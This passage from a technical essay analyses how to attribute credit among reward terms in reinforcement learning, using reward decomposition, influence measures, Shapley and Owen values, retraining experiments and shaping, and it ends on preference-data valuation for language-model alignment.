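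That result is easy to overinterpret because a Q-difference compares two actions at a single step, after which the trained policy takes over. If a competent lander can recover from either action, it will probably land safely, and the Q-values for landing and crashing will barely differ between the two actions. The crash penalty could therefore look unimportant in the finished agent even if it was essential during training.

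*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that later researchers have often combined these explanations with other methods. Among methods that explain an agent through the outcomes it expects, the survey counts 16 that describe future states and 10 that describe future rewards.

### MacGlashan and colleagues' influence measure

MacGlashan and colleagues at Sony AI extended reward decomposition to agents with continuous actions, such as torques. They also wanted a single number for how much each reward term affects a decision. Their ideal measure, "optimal influence", is the distance between the actions chosen by the best policy for the full reward and the best policy for the reward without term i.

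Finding the second policy would require solving a new learning problem for every term. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore keep the existing Q-values and measure how the direction of the next small policy improvement changes when they drop a term:

$$I_i(s)=\lambda\,\bigl\lVert\nabla_a Q(s,\bar a)-\nabla_a Q_{\neg i}(s,\bar a)\bigr\rVert$$

Here ā is the policy's current action, λ is a step size, and Q¬ᵢ is the total Q-value minus term i, which makes influence a leave-one-out measure. The gradient ∇ₐ is the direction of change in the action that raises the Q-value fastest.

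Because the Q-values are additive, the formula simplifies to λ|wᵢ| times the length of term i's own gradient. A term that contributes nearly the same amount whatever the agent does can therefore have almost no influence, even if it makes up a large part of the return. MacGlashan and colleagues illustrate this with a term whose Q-value is high but almost flat.

Each term's influence is usually divided by the sum over all terms to give its fractional influence. This can hide differences between terms when the reward has few of them. If only two terms respond to the action, and the chosen action is at an interior peak of the total Q-value, their gradients must cancel, so each has a fractional influence of 50%, whatever the weights.

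For Lunar Lander, MacGlashan and colleagues averaged fractional influence over ten training runs:

- The reward for landing, which the agent receives only at the end of a successful run, had no meaningful influence in the earliest part of training.
- The crash penalty had a high influence at first, which then declined. They suggest that the agent first learns to avoid crashing.
- The shaping terms for position, angle and velocity kept a large influence throughout, which they regard as possible overreliance on shaping.
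- Several other terms never had much influence and might be unnecessary or need more attention.

These findings agree with the 2019 result on shaping, but the same caution applies. The crash penalty's influence may have fallen because the lander no longer gets into situations where one action decides whether it crashes.

A second experiment tested whether the measure is useful for fixing a reward. In a simulation of a two-legged robot crossing obstacles, the penalty for falling had the most influence early in training, when the agent made little forward progress and predicted little. MacGlashan and colleagues suspected that the penalty was discouraging exploration. To test this, they trained new agents with a weight on the penalty that started near 0.01 and rose towards 1. These agents made significantly more forward progress early in training.

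### TREX and the removal of behaviours

Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, explain how an agent balances its objectives by looking at what it does. They record the agent's runs under a stated preference, such as equal weight on speed and energy saving, then cut the runs into segments of 20 steps and group similar segments into clusters. They train a smaller policy on all the recorded data, and one more policy for each cluster, with that cluster left out. The difference in each objective's return between the full-data policy and one of the others measures the effect of the missing behaviour.

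The clearest results came from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with equal weight on the two objectives.

| Training data | Speed return | Energy-saving return |
|---|---|---|
| All clusters | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

Leaving out cluster 0 raised the speed return by 34% and lowered the energy-saving return by 15%. This is consistent with the video frames, which show small, slow hops in cluster 0. Leaving out cluster 1 also raised the speed return, by 24%, which is harder to explain because that cluster contained longer and faster strides. The effect of removing a behaviour presumably depends on which behaviours remain.

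Rajapakse and colleagues rank the clusters by the difference between the two relative changes, each multiplied by its preference weight. A cluster that helps both objectives can therefore score near zero. For a four-legged robot that had to cover distance in two directions, leaving out one cluster cut both returns by 13% to 14%, but that cluster's score was only 0.004. The HalfCheetah scores also appear to omit the preference weights, so they aren't comparable with those for the other robots.

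The smaller policies only approximate the original agent. For a swimming robot with a preference of 0.25 for speed, the policy trained on all the clusters had a speed return of 69.8, compared with the original agent's 51.3. This 36% gap is larger than the effect of removing any single cluster, which was at most 28%.

TREX is another leave-one-out method, but it removes clusters of behaviour and keeps every reward term. If two clusters contain similar behaviour, either may be able to replace the other, so both could get low scores.

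Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*, account for such interactions between recorded runs by fitting a model that predicts a policy's performance from the set of runs used to train it. The model covers cases where two runs matter only in combination. The rank correlation between their scores and leave-one-out results was 50% higher than for existing methods. However, leave-one-out is a questionable standard here because it has the same weakness with interchangeable runs.

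### Dividing the return

None of these methods calculates a Shapley value. A Shapley calculation divides a total among the reward terms, and for a trained agent that total could be at least three things: its average return, its choice between two actions, or the variation in its return. The worked examples below are illustrations, not published experiments.

For the average return, the coalition value is the expected weighted return from the terms in S, with the policy held fixed. If Gᵢ is the return from term i in one run,

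$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{i\in S}w_iG_i\Bigr]=\sum_{i\in S}w_i\,\mathbb{E}[G_i]$$

Adding term i changes v by wᵢE[Gᵢ] regardless of which terms are already included, so its Shapley value is wᵢE[Gᵢ]. The walking robot's shares are therefore the weighted returns of 40, 30 and −4, which an engineer could read directly from the log. Leave-one-out gives the same figures. Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari note the same property for the expected returns of assets in a portfolio in *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (2016).

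The Shapley calculation adds nothing for an agent that is already trained, because removing a reward term from the score doesn't change what the agent does. This differs from the outcome game that Beechey and colleagues defined for state features, where hiding a feature can change the agent's action and therefore its return.

Correlation does not change the formula, because expected values add whether or not the terms are correlated. In this game, copies of a term split its credit only because they split its weight. If the designer replaces the speed term with two copies, each at half the weight, each copy gets 20 and the other terms keep their shares.

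Correlation affects the returns before they are attributed, through the agent's behaviour, since the robot earns its speed return only while it stays upright. The Shapley values also give terms more credit when they are easy to earn. A bonus of 0.1 per step for staying upright would add 50 to every run of 500 steps and rank above speed, even if the robot would have stayed upright without it.

### Dividing a choice between two actions

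The choice between firing the engine and doing nothing gives a game in which the terms interact. Let v(S) be 1 if the terms in S together favour firing and 0 otherwise, including when there is a tie.

| Terms in S | Sum of Q-differences | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Landing | 1 | 1 |
| Crash avoidance | 4 | 1 |
| Fuel | −3 | 0 |
| Landing, crash avoidance | 5 | 1 |
| Landing, fuel | −2 | 0 |
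| Crash avoidance, fuel | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 2 | 1 |

Landing changes the choice only when it joins the empty coalition, which happens in a third of the orders. Crash avoidance changes it when it joins the empty coalition (a third of the orders), fuel alone (a sixth) or landing and fuel (a third). Fuel changes the choice from firing to not firing when it joins landing alone, in a sixth of the orders. The Shapley values are therefore

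$$\phi_{\text{landing}}=\tfrac13,\qquad \phi_{\text{crash}}=\tfrac13+\tfrac16+\tfrac13=\tfrac56,\qquad \phi_{\text{fuel}}=-\tfrac16$$

and they add up to 1. Leave-one-out gives all the credit to crash avoidance, because the agent would still fire without either of the others. Landing gets a third under the Shapley value because it would be enough by itself to justify firing, even though the minimal sufficient explanation doesn't need it.

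These values depend only on which coalitions favour firing, not on how strongly. If crash avoidance were worth +40 instead of +4, the Shapley values would be the same. But if the fuel penalty fell from 3 to 0.5, landing would outweigh it, and the values would change to 1/2 for landing, 1/2 for crash avoidance and 0 for fuel. The values also depend on how ties are treated. Only the empty coalition is tied here, but counting it as 1/2, as if the agent tossed a coin, reduces the total to divide to 1/2 and gives values of 1/6, 2/3 and −1/3, in the same order.

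Correlated reward terms split the credit in this game. Behaviour that leads to a safe landing also avoids a crash, so the landing and crash terms often favour the same action. Suppose each favours firing by 4, while fuel counts against it by 3. Either term is then enough to outweigh fuel, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/2 and fuel gets 0. Leave-one-out gives all three terms 0 because removing any one of them leaves the choice unchanged.

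The shares also depend on how finely the designer divides the reward. In the original example, landing and crash avoidance together receive 7/6. If the designer merges them into a single term worth +5, that term receives 1 and the share for fuel rises from −1/6 to 0, although the lander's behaviour is the same. In Lunar Lander, MacGlashan and colleagues count contact by the left and right legs as separate terms, while Juozapaitis and colleagues use one term for leg contact. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to split the code of a trained controller's reward function into components, which adds another possible source of variation.

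Correlation may cause errors in the Q-values themselves. If a robot usually moves its arm while driving, a network could attribute some of the reward for driving to the arm. *SLAC* (2025), a method for training real robots, prevents this by masking the parts of the action that cannot affect a given reward term. This game depends entirely on the signs of Q-differences, and without such a precaution, the signs of small differences may be unreliable.

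### Dividing the variation in return

An engineer may also want to know which term makes some runs score much better than others. Let Xᵢ be the weighted return from term i in one run, and let v(S) be the variance, across runs, of the sum of the Xᵢ in S. Adding term i to S changes v by

$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)=\operatorname{Var}(X_i)+2\sum_{j\in S}\operatorname{Cov}(X_i,X_j)$$

Each other term arrives before i in half of all orders, so half of the doubled covariance remains on average:

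$$\phi_i=\operatorname{Var}(X_i)+\sum_{j\ne i}\operatorname{Cov}(X_i,X_j)=\operatorname{Cov}\Bigl(X_i,\sum_jX_j\Bigr)$$

A term's Shapley value is its covariance with the total. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues prove this for any number of variables with finite variance, whatever their distribution. An analyst can therefore calculate the shares from the run logs without evaluating every coalition.

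Suppose the weighted returns from smoothness and speed have variances of 1 and 4 and a covariance of −1.5, perhaps because faster runs incur a larger penalty for jerky movements. The variance of their sum is 1 + 4 − 3 = 2. The Shapley value of smoothness is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and that of speed is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. Averaging over the two orders gives the same value for smoothness, which adds 1 to the variance if it comes first and removes 2 if it comes second.

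The negative share means that smoothness offsets some of the variation due to speed. It does not indicate whether the smoothness term improved the average return. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues compare a variable with a negative share to a financial hedge, which reduces the risk of a portfolio.

Of the three games, this is the only one in which the correlation between the terms' returns appears in the formula.

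| Correlation between returns | Total variance | Smoothness | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 2 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2.5 | 5.5 |

The correlation depends on the test conditions as well as on the policy. If some floors are icy, the robot may lose both speed and stability on them, so the two returns would rise and fall together. Testing only on dry floors could remove that correlation and change the shares, even though the policy would be the same.

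In the variance game, a merged term receives the sum of the separate shares. That isn't true of the standard deviation, which Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues also study. The total standard deviation in the example is √2, or about 1.41, and smoothness gets 0.21 while speed gets 1.21. The share for smoothness is therefore positive here but negative in the variance game, even though both totals describe the same spread of returns.

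### Variance shares in language-model training

Variance matters directly in GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common way to train language models. GRPO generates several answers to the same prompt and scores each one. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. When the reward is a sum of terms, each term's share of the variance in the advantages is its covariance with the total reward, divided by the variance of the total reward.

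A reward on a large scale can therefore dominate the sum. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives an example with three rewards in which the variance of the third is 14.17, about 91% of the variance of the sum. Correlation also affects the size of the advantages. With the variances of 1 and 4 above, an answer that scores 2 points above the mean has an advantage of 1.41 if the correlation is −0.75 and 0.71 if it is 0.75.

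*MO-GRPO* (2025) normalises each reward separately before adding them, so their scales no longer matter. If K rewards are uncorrelated, each then has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage. But normalising doesn't remove the effect of correlation between rewards. If two of three normalised rewards have a correlation of 0.9 and the third is independent, the correlated ones each account for about 40% of the variance of the sum and the third for about 21%.

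A term's share of the return can differ greatly from its share of the variance of the advantages. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studied a shaping reward that could dominate the advantages even though its contribution to the return was bounded. Changing its coefficient over a tenfold range had no consistent effect on the size of the advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancelled the change. Training collapsed at every setting. An analyst who looked only at shares of the return could have missed the term responsible.

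### Why a finished policy can't show the effect of training without a term

All three games use the same policy, which the agent learned from all the reward terms. Removing a term changes how the analyst scores that policy or compares its actions, but it doesn't retrain the agent. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge this limit in reward decomposition, where changing the weights on the separate Q-values doesn't show what to expect once the agent has optimised its policy for the new weights.

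For some rewards, removing a term would not change the best policy. Zhang and colleagues describe aligned objectives, for which a single policy is optimal whatever the weights. Two aligned terms could have returns of 40 and 30, and removing either could leave the same policy optimal. A policy that compromises between two conflicting terms could have the same returns, so the returns alone don't distinguish the two cases.

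The Q-differences compare the chosen action with an alternative, which may make them seem more informative, but they assume that the agent will follow its current policy afterwards. Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a path or over rough ground, where it can crawl or run.

| Route | Speed return | Stability return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Rough ground, crawling | 1 | 2 | 3 |
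| Rough ground, running | 6 | −6 | 0 |

A robot trained on both terms takes the path, and it would crawl if someone placed it on the rough ground. At the start, the path's Q-value is therefore higher than the rough ground's by 2 for speed and 0 for stability. The action-choice game gives all the credit to speed. Dropping the stability term from the Q-values doesn't change the choice, since the path still has the higher value, 3 to 1.

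But a robot trained on speed alone would run over the rough ground and earn 6. The stability term keeps the robot on the path by making it a bad choice to run on the rough ground, where the trained robot never goes. Stability's share of the return game, 2 of the 5 points, doesn't reveal this effect, and in the variance game both terms get zero if every run is the same. To find out that the route depends on the stability term, the engineer would have to train another robot without it.

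## Reward terms that are removed before retraining

To measure what each reward term contributed to training, an analyst can repeat the training with every subset of the terms. Let π_S be the policy that results when the reward contains only the terms in S, and let M be a measure of how well a policy performs. The coalition value is then

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[M(\pi_S)\bigr]$$

where the expectation is over training runs. This is the retraining game. It needs a test measure that is the same for every coalition, a policy for the empty coalition, and enough runs per coalition to tell the terms' contributions from chance.

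No published study appears to have retrained a policy for every subset of its reward terms and reported the Shapley values. In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) trained 517 policies for simulated users who point at targets and press buttons. They varied the weights on a bonus for completing the task, a term for distance to the target and a penalty for effort. They found the distance term essential and the effort term optional. However, they judged the terms by how success and completion time changed with the weights, and did not divide a performance total among the terms.

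Other papers have applied Shapley values to training with different players. *Data-Driven Evaluation of Training Action Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses training actions as the players, *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) uses time steps, *SAVOIR* (2026) uses utterances in a conversation, and *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses cooperating agents.

The computation required is probably one reason for the gap. Selder and colleagues put the training time for a single change to the reward at 12 to 72 hours on a modern workstation. At that rate, three terms with five runs per coalition would take 20 to 120 days, unless the analyst could approximate some policies without training them. *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on training a language model to do research, reports that testing every combination of its auxiliary rewards would have exceeded the compute budget.

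*DR Tulu* instead tested its reward for citations by switching it off at step 650 and continuing training to step 1,300. The average score was 61.2 without the citation reward and 60.6 with it. This comparison measures the term's effect only in the second half of training. The same model's reward for correct formatting reached its maximum early, so removing it at step 650 might have made little difference even if the model had needed it to get started. A study of reward terms therefore has to report which term was absent and when.

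Another shortcut is to add the terms one at a time. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (2026) did this with seven versions of a currency-trading reward. Results worsened from the first version to the second, recovered over the next three, slipped at the sixth and were best at the seventh. Each change is a marginal contribution for only one order of adding the terms, so a penalty that worsened results when added second might have improved them if added sixth.

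### Legged robots trained on every subset of three terms

*MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the full game. They trained a simulated four-legged robot without a hand-written reward. A language model compared pairs of recorded runs separately on velocity tracking, stability and smoothness. A network learned from these comparisons to give any state of the robot three scores, one for each criterion. The reward was the change in the weighted sum of the scores from one step to the next. On flat ground, the weights were 1.5 for velocity, 1.0 for stability and 0.1 for smoothness.

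Chen and colleagues then trained policies on each of the seven non-empty subsets of the three terms. They trained every reward model on comparisons of the same 2,000 pairs of runs and averaged the results over three random seeds. They tested all the policies with the same expert-designed reward, which none of them had trained on.

They plot the learning curves and describe the outcomes in words. The numbers in the last column of the table are illustrative and fit those descriptions. The value for the empty coalition is assumed to be 0 because they didn't test it.

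| Terms in S | Outcome in *MAPL* | Illustrative v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | No run | 0 |
| Velocity | Near zero | 0 |
| Stability | Slightly better, no clear return | 1 |
| Smoothness | Some useful behaviour, low return | 5 |
| Velocity, stability | No improvement | 1 |
| Velocity, smoothness | Faster learning and a higher return than smoothness alone | 10 |
| Stability, smoothness | Faster learning, similar final return to smoothness alone | 5 |
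| All three | Nearly twice the best pair | 19 |

With these numbers, the Shapley value of velocity is

$$\phi_{\text{velocity}}=\tfrac13(0)+\tfrac16(1-1)+\tfrac16(10-5)+\tfrac13(19-5)=5.5$$

The same calculation gives 3.5 for stability and 10 for smoothness. Leave-one-out gives 14, 9 and 18, which is the same ranking, but these scores add up to 41, more than twice the total. They add up to too much because each term is worth most when the other two are present. Leave-one-out assigns too little credit when the contributors are interchangeable.

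Real measurements show the same excess. In *Learning to Manipulate Amorphous Materials*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated scraper to spread soft material over a table and counted the grid cells that the material covered. The policy trained with the full reward covered 336 cells. Removing each of the reward's four terms in turn and retraining reduced coverage by 242, 162, 18 and 9 cells. These drops indicate which term is most important to keep, but they add up to 431, so they can't be shares of the 336.

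Smoothness ranks first in the *MAPL* example even though it has the smallest weight. Chen and colleagues call it the less important term because raising its weight led to low returns. The two findings are compatible, since a robot can depend on a small amount of a term and do badly with a lot of it. The label "smoothness" may also be misleading, because the instructions for judging it told the language model to prefer runs with less stumbling. Part of the term's credit may therefore belong to the robot staying on its feet.

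A single share also doesn't show where the credit came from. In the illustrative game, velocity is worth nothing alone. Its share of 5.5 is made up of 2.5, which is half of a joint gain of 5 with smoothness, and 3, which is a third of a gain of 9 that appears only with all three terms. *CO-GRAFT* (2026) reports this kind of breakdown for the roles within a trained search agent. With one language model, the reasoning role added 0.1 points by itself but had a Shapley value of 10.3, nearly all of it from combinations with other roles. An engineer who copied the velocity term into another robot's reward because of its 5.5 share could get no benefit.

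### Test measure, empty coalition and random seeds

Choosing the shared test measure is a judgement about what matters, and it can decide how the reward terms rank. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) retrained a tool-using language model with each of five reward terms removed in turn. Removing the term for the quality of arguments passed to tools lowered the score on one benchmark by 4.2 points but raised it on another. The term's leave-one-out score would therefore be positive on the first benchmark and negative on the second.

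The empty coalition is awkward because an agent with no reward has nothing to learn from, so the analyst has to pick a stand-in, such as an untrained network or a robot that stands still. This problem doesn't arise when the players are parts of a learning algorithm. *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025), for example, adds a penalty for irreversible actions and a way of undoing mistakes to Q-learning. Removing both leaves ordinary Q-learning, which still learns from the environment's reward.

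The choice of stand-in for v(∅) can't affect the ranking, because in a game with n players, v(∅) enters every player's Shapley value with the same weight, −1/n. If the untrained robot in the *MAPL* example scored −3 instead of 0, each share would rise by 1, to 6.5, 4.5 and 11. The ratios between shares would change, so a claim that one term matters "twice as much" as another depends on the stand-in. With a high enough v(∅), some shares would turn negative.

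Variation between random seeds is a more serious problem. Suppose the test score varies between runs with standard deviation σ, and the analyst trains m policies per coalition. With three terms, the difference between two Shapley values has a standard error of σ/√m. At three runs per coalition, two terms must differ by about 1.1σ before the gap exceeds what chance would usually produce. The gap of 2 between velocity and stability in the example would meet this threshold only if σ were below about 1.8. The difference between two leave-one-out values has a 41% larger standard error because it compares one pair of coalitions instead of averaging over two pairs, but leave-one-out needs fewer coalitions.

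*RLDISCOVER* (2026) compares a full system for discovering learning algorithms with five reduced versions on eight problems, using three runs for each combination. The full system had the best average, 0.731 against 0.687 to 0.704 for the reduced versions, but none of the five differences was statistically significant. Three runs may be too few to detect such differences, so a ranking of the five reduced versions would mean very little.

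### Credit splitting and rank reversal

Suppose a reward has k interchangeable terms, such as penalties on tilt, tilt rate and body height. Any one of them is enough to teach the robot to stay upright, and we assume for now that adding the others doesn't change the policy. Together they add 6 to the test measure. An independent speed term adds 2 whatever other terms are present.

Whatever order the terms are added in, the first of the k terms adds 6 and the rest add nothing. Each is equally likely to come first, so each has a Shapley value of 6/k. The speed term's Shapley value is always 2.

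| Interchangeable terms, k | Shapley value of each | Shapley value of speed | Leave-one-out, each | Leave-one-out, speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The terms tie at k = 3, and speed ranks first at k = 4, although staying upright is still worth three times as much as speed. The rows differ only in how many ways the designer wrote down the same requirement. Leave-one-out reverses the ranking with just two copies.

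Actual reward terms are seldom perfect substitutes, and how much they overlap depends on the measure. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) trained language models with a reward for getting the basic elements of an answer right, a reward for combining them correctly, or both. Either reward alone gave comparable accuracy on the basic elements, so the two would split most of the credit on that measure. The share of completely correct answers was higher with both, so neither fully replaced the other.

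*MCP Bridge* (2025) gives a case where leave-one-out could mislead. A small model rewarded only for formatting its tool calls correctly reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 67.1%, compared with 67.4% when it was also rewarded for choosing the right tool. Leave-one-out therefore attributes 0.3 points to the tool-selection reward. That reward's Shapley value would be the average of 0.3 and the gain from using it alone, which could be much larger. The two scores also come from different training algorithms, so even the 0.3-point difference may not be due to the reward.

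### A duplicate also doubles the weight

A copied sensor reading leaves a fixed controller's output unchanged, and a refitted model can ignore the copy. Copied reward terms, however, add up. Two speed terms, each with a weight of 1, are equivalent to one speed term with a weight of 2, so a robot trained with both may learn to run faster than is safe.

Suppose the robot chooses a forward speed u between 0 and 2.5 metres per second. The speed term is u and the stability term is −u²/2. With weights w₁ and w₂, the robot maximises w₁u − w₂u²/2, so it learns the speed w₁/w₂, capped at 2.5. Without a speed term, it stands still. The test measure is the average distance covered before a fall, which is 10u − 4u² metres. The robot covers 6 metres at a speed of 1 metre per second and 4 metres at a speed of 2, and it falls immediately at 2.5.

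| Reward | Each speed term | Stability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One speed term, weight 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Two copies, weight 1 each | 0.33 | 3.33 | 4 |
| Two copies, weight ½ each | 1.33 | 3.33 | 6 |
| Two copies, combined weight always 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

In the second row, the first copy of the speed term to join the stability term adds 6 metres, and the second subtracts 2. Each copy's share falls by much more than half, from 3 to 0.33. An engineer might conclude that speed barely matters, when the problem is that the reward gives it too much weight.

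Halving the weights restores the original policy for the full reward but not for the smaller coalitions. With only one half-weight copy present, the robot moves at 0.5 metres per second and covers 4 metres. The copies are true duplicates only if their combined weight stays at 1 whenever at least one is present, as in the last row. Studies that set a term's weight to zero don't keep the combined weight constant in this way, so their results mix the loss of information with a change in the balance between the remaining terms.

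In the last row, the policy is the same as with one speed term, but stability's share has risen from 3 to 4. The robot covers ground only if it has both kinds of term, so in each order all the credit goes to the term that first gives it both. With two speed terms, stability comes after at least one of them in two-thirds of the orders instead of half. When two terms work only together, duplicating one shifts some of its credit to the other and splits the rest between the copies.

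*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) describes a practical case of redundancy. Its agents, which operate software through a graphical interface, earned rewards for reaching milestones. Adding a second, denser reward for progress to successful attempts lowered performance. Removing that reward from failed attempts, where the milestones gave too little guidance, lowered performance more than any other change tested.

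### Grouping correlated terms and the Owen value

The simplest remedy is to merge the terms that reward the same behaviour, so that they are all present or all absent. When four terms reward staying upright, the merged term gets 6 and speed gets 2, and the number of coalitions falls from 32 to 4. In the example with two speed terms of fixed combined weight, merging returns the shares to 3 and 3. But the analyst then learns nothing about the individual terms.

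The Owen value keeps the two speed terms separate. Guillermo Owen, who is not the Owen of Owen and Prieur's work on regression, proposed it in 1977 for games whose players belong to groups. Like the Shapley value, it averages marginal contributions, but only over orders in which the members of each group arrive consecutively. The values within a group add up to the group's Shapley value in the game where the groups are the players. The two speed terms get 1.5 each and stability gets 3, so adding a copy of the speed term no longer reduces the total credit for speed.

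However, the analyst has to choose the groups, and the result can depend heavily on that choice. The table shows the Owen values calculated from the illustrative *MAPL* numbers.

| Groups | Velocity | Stability | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No groups (Shapley value) | 5.5 | 3.5 | 10 |
| Stability with smoothness | 7 | 2.75 | 9.25 |
| Velocity with stability | 4.75 | 2.75 | 11.5 |
| Velocity with smoothness | 4.75 | 5 | 9.25 |

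Velocity ranks well above stability if stability and smoothness are grouped, and slightly below it if velocity and smoothness are grouped. There is a case for either grouping, but the purpose here is to prevent substitutes from splitting credit. Stability and smoothness both discourage falls and stumbles, so they seem to reward similar behaviour. An analyst looking at the logs might group velocity and smoothness because they make the best pair, but terms that work well together are complements.

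A more defensible test is to train a policy on each term alone and check whether the policies behave alike. Those runs are already part of the retraining game, so the test requires no extra training. It still needs a threshold for "alike", which the analyst should set before seeing the shares.

### Shaping terms and the training budget

Some reward terms shouldn't affect the final policy at all. Potential-based shaping assigns each state a potential Φ(s), such as a score for being close to the goal, and pays the robot for changes in it:

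$$F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

Over a long run, the discounted shaping rewards cancel in pairs. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) remains. The robot can't influence its starting state, so shaping adds the same total to every policy and doesn't change their ranking. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that the optimal policy is the same with or without such a term.

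If training always found the optimal policy, a shaping term would be a null player with a Shapley value of zero, but real training stops early. Suppose that, after a fixed amount of training, a robot reaches its goal in 20% of trials with a task bonus alone, in 80% with the bonus and shaping, and never without the bonus. Shaping then gets (0 + 60)/2 = 30 points and the bonus gets 50. If much longer training raised the success rate to 90% with or without shaping, shaping would get 0 and the bonus 90. Both divisions are correct, but for different amounts of training, so a published share is incomplete without the training budget.

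*FIERCE* (2026) reports how removing a penalty on risky behaviour affected a robot arm's success rate and learning speed. Without the penalty, success after 300 practice attempts was 82% instead of 91% on one task and 88% instead of 93% on another. The effect on speed looks larger. Without the penalty, the robot first reached 80% success after 270 attempts instead of 180 on the first task, and after 210 instead of 150 on the second.

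In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) tested reward shaping on a simulated running humanoid. They trained it ten times with a baseline reward alone, ten times with added terms that directly rewarded an upright body, a set height and regular joint positions, and ten times with those terms in potential-based form. They compared the policies by total baseline reward.

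Potential-based shaping gave only slightly higher returns and slightly faster learning, so its credit in a retraining game would be small. But it made training more dependable, with a variance between runs of 0.95, compared with 2.03 for the baseline alone. A coalition value that averages over runs doesn't reflect that benefit. The direct terms gave slightly lower returns than the baseline, which would make their joint share negative. They did correct a gait with inward-turned legs that often ended the baseline robot's run during fast turns, but this correction counted for little in the test measure.

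Jeon and colleagues also varied each shaping term's weight from a tenth to ten times its normal value. With large weights on the direct terms, the robot maintained its posture at the expense of running. Changing the weights on the potential-based terms had far less effect.

Their version wasn't exactly policy-invariant, because they found training more stable when they left γ out of the shaping formula. A short calculation, which is not in their paper, shows what this does. In a run that doesn't end early, the discounted total becomes

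$$\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\bigl[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr]=-\Phi(s_0)+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\Phi(s_{t+1})$$

The last term rewards the potential directly, with a weight of 1 − γ. The discount factor was 0.99, so the potential-based upright-body term, with a nominal weight of 1, had the long-run effect of a direct term with a weight of 0.01. The direct version had a weight of 5. Even with ten times its nominal weight, the potential-based term would be fifty times weaker than the direct version. This difference probably explains much of the potential-based term's robustness.

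*MAPL* uses the same undiscounted difference for its entire reward. If the formula included γ, the reward would be nothing but shaping, and every policy would be equally good in theory. Without γ, the robot has the same optimal policies as it would if the weighted scores themselves were the reward, provided that no fall ends the run. Chen and colleagues nevertheless found that using the scores directly as the reward produced substantially worse policies and slowed learning on all four terrains. The coalition values in a retraining game can therefore depend on how the designer writes each term, even when the players and their preference weights stay the same.

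## Preference datasets combined in language-model alignment

An analyst could skip most of the retraining if the policy for a coalition could be derived from the policies trained on each of its members alone. In theory, this is possible for one family of methods for aligning language models, which here means training them to give the responses that people prefer. The data are triples of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response, and developers often combine triples from several sources.

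Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) use Shapley values to measure the contributions of nine sources of preference data in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*. Each source is a player, and the coalition value v(S) is the average score that a reward model gives to responses chosen by a model aligned to the sources in S. The reward model is a network trained to predict preferences.

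Nine sources form 512 coalitions. The empty coalition is the base model before alignment, so it needs no stand-in, unlike the robot with no reward. The other 511 would each require a separate alignment, or 1,533 alignments at three runs per coalition. Tamine and colleagues need only nine alignments, one for each source.

### Multiplying the single-source policies

Suppose that r(x, y) is the reward for giving response y to prompt x. Training on reward alone can pull a model far from sensible language, so developers usually add a penalty for departing from a reference model π₀. The standard penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. For each prompt, training maximises

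$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)$$

where β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\bigl(r(x,y)/\beta\bigr)$$

The reward "tilts" the reference model by multiplying each response's probability by an exponential factor. If source i has reward rᵢ and the rewards in a coalition add up, the factors multiply:

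$$\pi_S(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}r_i(x,y)/\beta\Bigr)\propto\frac{\prod_{i\in S}\pi_i(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)^{|S|-1}}$$

Each single-source policy πᵢ contains one factor of π₀, so the product of these policies contains |S| factors. The coalition's policy should have only one, so the formula divides out the other |S| − 1.

For example, suppose source 1 doubles the weight of detailed answers and source 2 halves the weight of rude ones.

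| Answer | Base model | Source 1 | Source 2 | Both sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Detailed | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
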